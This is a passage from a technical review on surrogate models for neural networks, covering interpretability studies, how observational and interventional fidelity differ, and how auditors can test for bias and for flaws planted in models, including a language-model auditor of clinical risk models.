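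The directions can also overlap. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, removing one unit of d₁ also lowers the activations along d₂ by 0.3. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a limit on how much this overlap can distort the output after an intervention, and the limit is tighter when the directions are closer to perpendicular.

A feature can be a good predictor without affecting the output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), researchers trained autoencoders on models of a simplified English grammar. Some features matched parts of speech, such as adjectives, but changing them had no clear effect on what the model wrote. Features with predictable effects appeared only when the researchers added a causal term to the autoencoder's training objective. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes the general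 problem that people choose features by observing them but then use them to intervene.

In that paper's example, a single backward pass computed how sensitive the output was to each feature and closely predicted the interventions' effects. An analyst with a tree could run the same check on the features a mask would change. The check takes little compute, but it is reliable only for fairly small changes, and masks can make large ones.

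#### Training the model to be sparse

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid the autoencoder by making the model's own neurons sparse. Each MLP in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons and, after a ReLU, keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the weights sparse instead.

The neurons in the Sparse Transformer are much easier to describe than those in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the Sparse Transformer's neurons and 60.5% of the time for the ordinary transformer's.

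Small groups of neurons also control the model's predictions. Given a sentence about a hungry boy called Jack who went looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Eleven neurons alone preserve 95% of that probability, and switching them off leaves 20% of it, so they are nearly sufficient but not completely necessary.

Korznikov and colleagues knew the model's true neurons, so they could also check how well an autoencoder recovered them. They gave it the correct number of features and sparsity, then compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction the autoencoder had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, averaged 0.709. A tree built on either set of features would inherit these errors.

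The Sparse Transformer suits masks that switch neurons off better than masks that add constants. Adding a constant to 200 neurons would make at least 200 neurons active, whereas in normal use the later layers never receive more than eight active neurons from one MLP. The model is also tiny and was trained only on simple children's stories.

Even when a model has learned a decision tree, autoencoder features may not reveal it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to follow small decision trees. Another language model saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the rest. When the copies gave no explanations, the predicting model's accuracy was 75.0% with the examples alone and 74.9% with autoencoder features added. The test did not include interventions.

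### Trees fitted to OthelloGPT's neurons

The most direct test of trees and interventions in a transformer uses OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from random games. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate decision tree to each MLP neuron.

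Unlike the VGG16 tree, these trees imitate part of F instead of the head. They predict a neuron's activation from a description of the board: whether each square is empty or holds one of the player's or the opponent's pieces, which move came last, and which pieces it flipped. Each tree makes at most four tests in a row, and the researchers fitted it to 6,000 games.

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. The researchers then replaced such neurons with their trees' outputs across whole layers, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average values made the predictions much worse, so the trees preserved something those predictions depend on.

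For a more precise test, they turned each tree into rules by collecting the paths that lead to high activation. They could then look up which neurons should respond to a given pattern. The experiment went as follows for each of the 60 squares where a player can move:

1. Choose two three-square patterns that each make a move on that square legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Randomly choose one as the target and the other as the control.
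2. Use the trees to find the neurons that respond to the target pattern.
3. In 500 test games, collect positions that contain only the target pattern and positions that contain only the control pattern.
4. Set the chosen neurons to zero in both groups and measure the change in the model's probability for that square.

To keep the comparison fair, they chose patterns at equal distances from the centre of the board.

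| Effect on the legal move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The damage is clearly greater for the target pattern. The researchers describe it as 5 to 10 times as great, but that figure applies only to the stricter measures on 48 squares. They left out the 12 squares near the centre after finding weaker results there. Across all 60 squares, the chance of a severe drop was three to four times as high, and the average drop in probability was not quite twice as large.

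The intervention also failed in over 70% of target positions, where the legal move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves. The trees may also have missed some relevant neurons, since a tree with four tests can't express a rule with five conditions.

The trees select neurons that are active when the target pattern is present, and zeroing an active neuron changes more than zeroing an inactive one. Some of the difference in damage between the patterns may therefore come from making a larger change. A further control could measure this effect by switching off equally active neurons that the trees did not select.

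A high R² means that a tree accurately predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't show what the neuron does to the output. In the same study, the researchers used trees to rank neurons by how reliably they responded when the piece on square G2 had just flipped. Of the top four, two wrote into the residual stream that the square now belonged to the opponent, but the other two had different functions.

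As of December 2026, OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters, appears to be the largest transformer in which researchers have fitted trees to neurons and then switched off neurons chosen using the trees. The version of VGG16 that Hada and colleagues used, a convolutional network, has about 65 million. Work on larger models uses related methods. For example, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) extract rules from large language models and link them to activations whose removal disrupts the behaviour those rules describe.

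### Other surrogates tested by intervention

#### Predicting whether steering will work

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) fits trees to a language model's activations for a different purpose, to predict how well steering will work. The researchers steered a model towards 150 concepts by changing its activations and labelled 1.4 million of the resulting texts by how well the steering had worked. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict these labels from the model's internal activity during the first few steps of generation. On new concepts, the trees had an average F1 score of about 0.7.

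The researchers also used the trees to choose how strongly to steer, and got close to the best possible results with a small fraction of the usual effort. The trees don't identify which neurons to change. But they learned from the results of interventions, whereas the VGG16 tree learned only from ordinary images.

#### Programs in place of attention

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested a different kind of surrogate on larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters. Each attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens. The researchers had a language model write short Python programs that reproduce these weights from the text alone, then replaced some heads with the programs and ran the models.

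Their results bear on whether better mimics give better interventions, which the VGG16 experiments left open. Across pairs of heads and programs, a closer match to the original weights went with a smaller loss in the model's ability to predict text. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads.

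Part of this relationship may arise because the heads that were easiest to imitate often had little effect on the model's output. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, replacing the best-matched heads with programs was no better than deleting them until the researchers had replaced about a quarter of all heads. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the programs did better than deletion at every replacement level tested. High fidelity was therefore useful, but showing this required a comparison with deletion.

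#### Four tests for a surrogate rule

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard by requiring surrogates to pass tests of both kinds of fidelity. Tabular foundation models are transformers that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows, without further training. For each model, the researchers proposed a simple rule and asked whether it met four conditions:

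- its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's
- its case-by-case agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, is at least 0.8
- it still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model named in the rule.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. With two equally common classes, 0.8 means that the rule and model agree on 90% of cases.

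The rule for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. At one late layer, the model's attention assigns weights to the labelled rows, and the rule adds up the weights for each label. If, for a new row, two "yes" rows get weights of 0.6 and 0.1 and a "no" row gets 0.3, "yes" wins by 0.7 to 0.3. This rule passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the model's internal representations of each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. It passed all four tests on 43 of 49.

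The vote was the best simple rule for a third model, Mitra, but its accuracy was 4.5 points too low. No simple rule worked for the version of TabICLv2 that predicts quantities instead of classes.

TabPFNv2's pass rate seems at odds with another of the study's results, that the vote's average accuracy is 5.0 points below the model's. If the vote was within 3 points of the model on 40 datasets, it must have been at least 14 points worse on average on the other nine, unless the two results come from different tests. The vote matches the model less well when there are many classes, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

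The interventions support the rules. When the researchers made TabPFNv2's attention uniform at the layer where the vote takes place, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. This shows that the attention pattern is necessary, but not that the vote is the whole mechanism. Biloš and colleagues say that later layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

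They also used the rules to predict which changes to the data would cause errors. TabICLv2's rule depends on distances, so replacing each value with its rank in the column should cause errors. The replacement reduced TabICLv2's accuracy by 10.1 points and TabPFNv2's by 8.0, but Mitra's by only 0.4, because Mitra already converts its inputs in a similar way.

The study also found a clear case of overdetermination. TabICLv2 has two mechanisms for telling columns apart. Removing either one alone had little effect on a dataset designed to require them, but removing both lowered performance by 50 points.

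### Edits to a model's written reasoning

Much larger models fail a similar test when the intervention changes text instead of activations. People often ask a language model to fill in a checklist or a marking scheme before it gives a decision, expecting that correcting the checklist will also correct the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

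The researchers chose tasks where a fixed calculation turns the written structure into the right decision. For example, a model marking a chemistry answer ticks true-or-false items, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true ones. Together, the structure and the calculation are a surrogate for the model's decision. The researchers checked whether the model's decision matched this surrogate, then edited the structure and gave it back to the model with the original input.

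The averages over the 12 models are:

| Task | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims through sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Predicting a program's output from a written trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |

The first two columns of results correspond to observational and interventional fidelity. Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is the share of cases where the model followed its structure before the edit but not after. They report a gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks.

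Larger models were not consistently better. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched its own program trace 74% of the time before an edit but only 17% afterwards. On chemistry marking, it matched 83% of the time both before and after. The results may differ because a capable model can work out a program's output directly from the code, without using the trace, but can't calculate a grade without the point values in the marking scheme.

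The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is worrying for anyone who relies on corrections, such as a doctor who fixes a mistake in a diagnostic checklist.

Some failures may be calculation errors rather than failures to use the edited structure. Most of the problem disappeared when the models passed the structure to an external tool for the calculation. Using the tool resembles replacing a network's head with the tree, because the surrogate then makes the decision. Stronger instructions helped only a little, but training the models to prefer answers that follow the edited structure helped substantially.

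## What fidelity scores tell the auditor of a large model

An auditor who cannot inspect a large model may have to rely on a surrogate and a single fidelity score, such as 98% agreement. If the score comes from a representative sample, the auditor can expect the surrogate to match the model on about 98% of similar cases. Most auditors need to answer a narrower question, such as whether the model treats one group unfairly or whether a reported fault is real.

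### Errors concentrated in one group

Overall fidelity is an average of the fidelity within each group, weighted by the group's size. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on a share d of all cases, its disagreement within a group that makes up a share s can be as high as d/s, up to a maximum of 100%. With 98% overall agreement, the limits are:

| Group's share of all cases | Highest possible disagreement within the group |
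|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 100% |

The surrogate could therefore be wrong about every member of a 2% group and right about everyone else. Reporting fidelity for each leaf, as State and colleagues do for surrogate trees, would reveal this only if the group made up most of a leaf.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies across groups. They trained neural networks on four datasets and fitted a small decision tree to each network's decisions. One network predicted which of about 20,000 law students would pass the bar exam. For the worst-served of five racial groups, the tree's agreement with this network was 11.5 percentage points below the average for all students. On the other three datasets, the worst-served group was only about one point below average. The gap arose even though none of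 the models received race or sex as an input.

Oversampling the smaller groups when fitting the trees did not reliably close the gaps in fidelity between groups. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so an auditor needs to measure fidelity for every group.

The 4,612 cases needed for a margin of 2 points would all have to come from the group. A random sample would need about 230,000 cases to include that many members of a 2% group, so sampling the group deliberately requires far fewer cases.

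Even high fidelity in every group does not guarantee that the tree gives the right picture of the network's fairness. Suppose an auditor uses a tree to find out whether a network approves two groups at different rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the tree = gap in the network + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2)

where the error is the tree's output minus the network's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Suppose the network approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. The tree disagrees with it on 5% of each group, but it rejects the extra 5% in group 1 and approves the extra 5% in group 2. It then approves 55% of both groups. The network's 10-point gap has disappeared, although fidelity is 95% in each group. An auditor who can query the network should calculate the approval rates from its own outputs, which makes the tree unnecessary for this question.

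Language models that imitate survey respondents are similarly uneven. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best model's agreement with real respondents was 0.85 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.69 for the oldest people and 0.40 for conservatives. The paper treats these differences as suggestive because the subgroups are small.

### When the scores match but the disparity does not

A surrogate can learn a model's scores well before it learns how the model's performance differs between groups. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, studied this with a language model that scores online comments for toxicity. They measured its performance for each group by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment about the group scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The disparity is the difference between two groups' AUCs. They had deliberately biased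 the model during training, so they knew the disparity was about 0.14.

A small language model was fitted to the audited model's scores, using more and more queries. The surrogate's scores and rankings came close to the audited model's after a few hundred queries, but its disparity came close only after about 500 to 750. Before that, the disparity often had the right direction but the wrong size.

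The delay is understandable because the AUC depends on the order of scores within a group. Suppose the audited model gives a toxic comment 0.51 and a harmless one 0.49, while the surrogate gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Each score is off by only 0.02, but the surrogate reverses their order. Many such reversals in one group would change its AUC while barely affecting the average error.

Hartmann and colleagues' auditing method, BAFA, fits two small surrogate models instead of relying on a single faithful one. Both must match the scores collected so far to within 0.01, but one has the largest disparity the method can find and the other has the smallest. BAFA then queries the audited model on the comments where the two surrogates' scores differ most. The new scores rule out some of the remaining possibilities, so the range between the two disparities tends to shrink. BAFA uses the middle of that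 range as its estimate.

BAFA needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling that kept the groups in proportion. In another test, where GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. After 100 queries on the biographies, however, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for the simpler sampling, so an auditor limited to very few queries would do better without BAFA.

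The range between the two surrogates does not always contain the true disparity. It did so more than 95% of the time for the comments, but less often for the biographies, where the small surrogates were very different from the audited model. Hartmann and colleagues add that even a narrow range covers only one measure at one moment and does not establish that a system is fair or harmless.

### Faithful to the model, but not to the data

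An auditor may also want to know how accurate a model is, and a faithful surrogate can be misleading about that. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula's fidelity was high, with an R² of 0.92 against the network. Against the actual costs, the results were:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
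|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted directly to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network explains 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the ordinary linear formula. The surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, and that 8% could easily contain most of the network's advantage over the formula.

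This explains why the surrogate loses the network's advantage, but not why it does so much worse than the ordinary formula. If Eshbaugh had fitted both formulas by least squares and scored them on the same data, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² to about 0.98. That is hard to believe, so part of the gap probably comes from fitting or sampling.

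Fidelity can also change when the population does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on the two ends. Lower errors are better:

| Income range | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
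| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same in the middle and at the top. The surrogate is much less accurate than the network in the middle but more accurate at the top, where the network's own predictions became much worse. An auditor who tracked only fidelity would have missed this.

### Eleven language models as surrogates for each other

Researchers often study an open language model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also apply to a closed model. *Surrogate Fidelity* tests whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. These include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, which newer models have since overtaken. The surrogates are other language models, not decision trees, and were not fitted to their targets.

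The main test uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 prompts that each contain a passage and a true-or-false question about it. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across the prompts. To measure attribution fidelity, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how much ℓ changed, and calculated the squared correlation between the two models' changes. Attribution fidelity resembles interventional fidelity, since both models receive the same intervention, but it compares the size of the effects instead of the final answers.

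Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was lower for every pair. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed the same.

Random variation in the models' answers explains almost none of this gap, because repeated runs were consistent enough to allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the agreement is trivial, however, since deleting the question itself moves most models away from their original answer. The researchers estimated the trivial part by shuffling one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models gave the same answers. The shuffled effects still had a fidelity of 0.175. For sentences from the passage alone, fidelity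 was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so 0.404 is a cleaner estimate of how far the models agree about the evidence.

#### Attention patterns

The models' attention patterns agreed much more closely, with a median squared correlation of 0.904 among the open models for average attention to each sentence. Yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's responses to deletions, so similar attention gives an auditor little evidence that two models reason alike.

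This comparison slightly understates how informative attention is, because attention is never negative, while deleting a sentence can push the answer either way. When the direction of the effects was ignored, average attention explained 20% of the variation in their size, or 14% for passage sentences. Average attention is therefore a modest guide to how much a sentence matters, but it gives almost no indication of which answer the sentence supports.

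#### Separating the prompts by their true answer

The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity looks different once the prompts are separated by their correct answer:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
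| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Prediction fidelity falls because much of it came from both models answering correctly. Suppose two models give log-odds that average 5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, prediction fidelity over all prompts is (25/29)² ≈ 0.74, even though the models' log-odds are unrelated among prompts with the same answer.

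On prompts that both models answer correctly, they agree more about the effects of deletions than about confidence, so it is too simple to say that models agree on the answer but disagree on why. Selecting such prompts also narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers prediction fidelity further, and the researchers present this comparison only as a diagnostic.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

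The same problem affects trees. If VGG16 and its tree made their mistakes independently, they would still agree on about 86% of the test images because both are right so often. An auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for the images the network gets wrong (about 217 for VGG16). A tree that reproduces many of those mistakes has captured something about the network beyond the correct labels.

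#### Where a surrogate is more reliable

Averages over many prompts can also hide cases where a surrogate works well. One experiment used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most strongly on a single sentence, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question worked 63% of the time in that same third, so some of Qwen's success was easy to achieve.

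Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help. This is a warning for auditors, who might naturally trust a surrogate most when it is confident.

Agreement about one intervention may not extend to another. On a harder reasoning test, the intervention was to rewrite the general instructions given to each model instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the new instructions, but the squared correlation between the changes in their log-odds was 0.095.

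The exact numbers do not apply to surrogate trees. A tree fitted to a network might follow it more closely than an independently trained model would, or less closely because the tree is so simple. An auditor using a surrogate tree still needs to test the particular kind of claim being made.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

To test whether an audit works, researchers need to already know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) therefore planted the flaws themselves. Using data from a stroke trial, they trained eight models to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. The models included neural networks, logistic regressions and two methods based on decision trees. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

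Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

- It predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients.
- It reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- It added an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could send invented patient records to a model and receive predictions, but it could not see the model's weights or code. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them. It audited every model three times, each time producing a surrogate formula and a list of problems.

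#### The surrogates

The formulas were very faithful. On test patients, their mean R² against the audited models' log-odds was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that an analyst had designed. They were least faithful to the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941. Their log-odds differed from the networks' by 0.269 on average, which would change a predicted risk of 50% to about 57%.

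The formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance. A small tree would be easier to read but probably less faithful.

A surrogate could have high fidelity and still miss the flaw. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across patients, and a surrogate matches the model exactly except in a 10% subgroup, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared error is 0.1, so its R² is 0.95. For a patient in that subgroup, the surrogate could predict a risk of 27% when the model predicts 50%.

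The analyst's formula, for example, contained only two interactions between inputs, so it could hardly represent a subgroup defined by several conditions. Yet its R² was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, including the flawed copies.

#### The reported problems

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A program Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they designed it knowing which kinds to look for and gave it a list of risk factors.

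The audits also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports by querying the models. For a reported jump in risk at age 70, for example, a program compared the model's average predictions just below and just above that age. A jump passed the check if it was at least 0.25 in log-odds. The results for all the checkable reports were:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
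| Passed | 434 |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 |
| Failed on average, but true for at least 5% of patients | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Sixty percent of the reports failed under the rule Liu and Yang had set in advance. That figure understates the auditor's reliability, since most of the failed reports described something real but small. But Liu and Yang added the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for the second one. The 164 reports in the last row, 15% of the total, are more serious because the programs could not find the reported problem in the model at all.

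Neither the surrogate's score nor the order of the list can replace these checks. When the audits found a planted flaw, it was almost always the first problem listed. But 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models also listed problems, and in 11 of those 21, the model did not have the first problem listed. A few more queries would confirm or rule out most of these reported problems, without data on real patients' outcomes.

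A faithful surrogate also reproduces the noise a model has learned, so an accurate report about the model may not be true of patients. The audits of the unaltered models produced 601 unexpected relationships, such as two symptoms together raising the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

The study used one auditor and one dataset, the planted flaws were fairly large, and the auditor knew from the instructions what kinds of problem to look for. Finding an unexpected kind of flaw in a much larger model would be harder. The audited models had only 25 inputs, whereas a language model accepts almost any text.

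### Fidelity as an official metric

Surrogate fidelity also appears in policy documents. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a Surrogacy Efficacy Score. The catalogue's example surrogate is a decision tree trained to imitate the original model, so the score measures observational fidelity.

The OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the metrics in the catalogue, but a company could still cite the listing to make a high score look like official approval. A regulator using such a score would at least need to specify the test cases and require separate results for each relevant group. If the company claims that the surrogate predicts the effects of interventions, the regulator should also ask for the surrogate's interventional fidelity.

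An auditor can also assess each of a tree's rules separately. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that learns decisions from a language model supervising a system's recovery from faults. The tree applies a rule without consulting the language model only after the model has confirmed that rule in more than one episode. If the language model contradicts a rule, the method splits it into narrower ones. If contradictions recur in a branch, the method always sends that branch's cases back to the language model.

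This prevents a high average from hiding a bad rule, but two confirmations are weak evidence. A rule that is wrong in 20% of cases would pass two independent checks 64% of the time. An auditor should require many more confirmations for decisions that affect people.

### What access each claim requires

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
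| The surrogate usually matches the model | Queries on ordinary cases |
| The model approves two groups at different rates | Queries and each person's group |
| The model is less accurate for one group | Queries, groups and correct labels |
| A reported fault is present in the model | Queries on inputs the auditor chooses |
| Deleting a sentence changes the model's confidence | Queries that return probabilities |
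| A mask on internal features works | The ability to change activations |
| A pattern in the model is true of real people | Data on real outcomes |

Access to a model's weights may add little when the claims are about its outputs. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of two unaltered neural networks. Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

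An auditor who can only send text to a closed model cannot test masks on it, because the auditor cannot read the model's features, fit a tree to them or change them. The auditor could fit the tree to an open model instead, but the tree would only approximate the open model, which itself differs from the closed one. The closed model may not even have corresponding features to mask. It would be better for the auditor to choose the masks and test cases and for the company to run them under supervision.

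When a language model explains its answers, an auditor can check whether its reasons are consistent with those answers, as with the stated weights in LAMP, but still has no access to the model's internals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which audits hiring systems based on language models, uses "fidelity" for this kind of consistency between an assessment, the applicant's resume and the system's permissions. It states that the audit does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

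Probabilities can be hard to obtain as well. *Surrogate Fidelity* left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces did not provide any. The other closed models returned probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, so "false" could be missing when a model was nearly certain of "true". This affected 15% of the deletions for GPT-4.1. Filling the gaps with an extreme value lowered the median attribution fidelity between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. The study instead excluded the incomplete cases, which avoids that distortion but removes many of the cases where the model is most confident.

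A company can also present a surrogate that looks faithful but hides the model's unfairness. The auditor therefore needs to query the model directly, on cases the company did not select.

Hosted models can also change between audits. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs of the sentence deletions, but those results had a correlation of only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier. An auditor should record the date and model version, and repeat a sample of the queries before relying on an old score.
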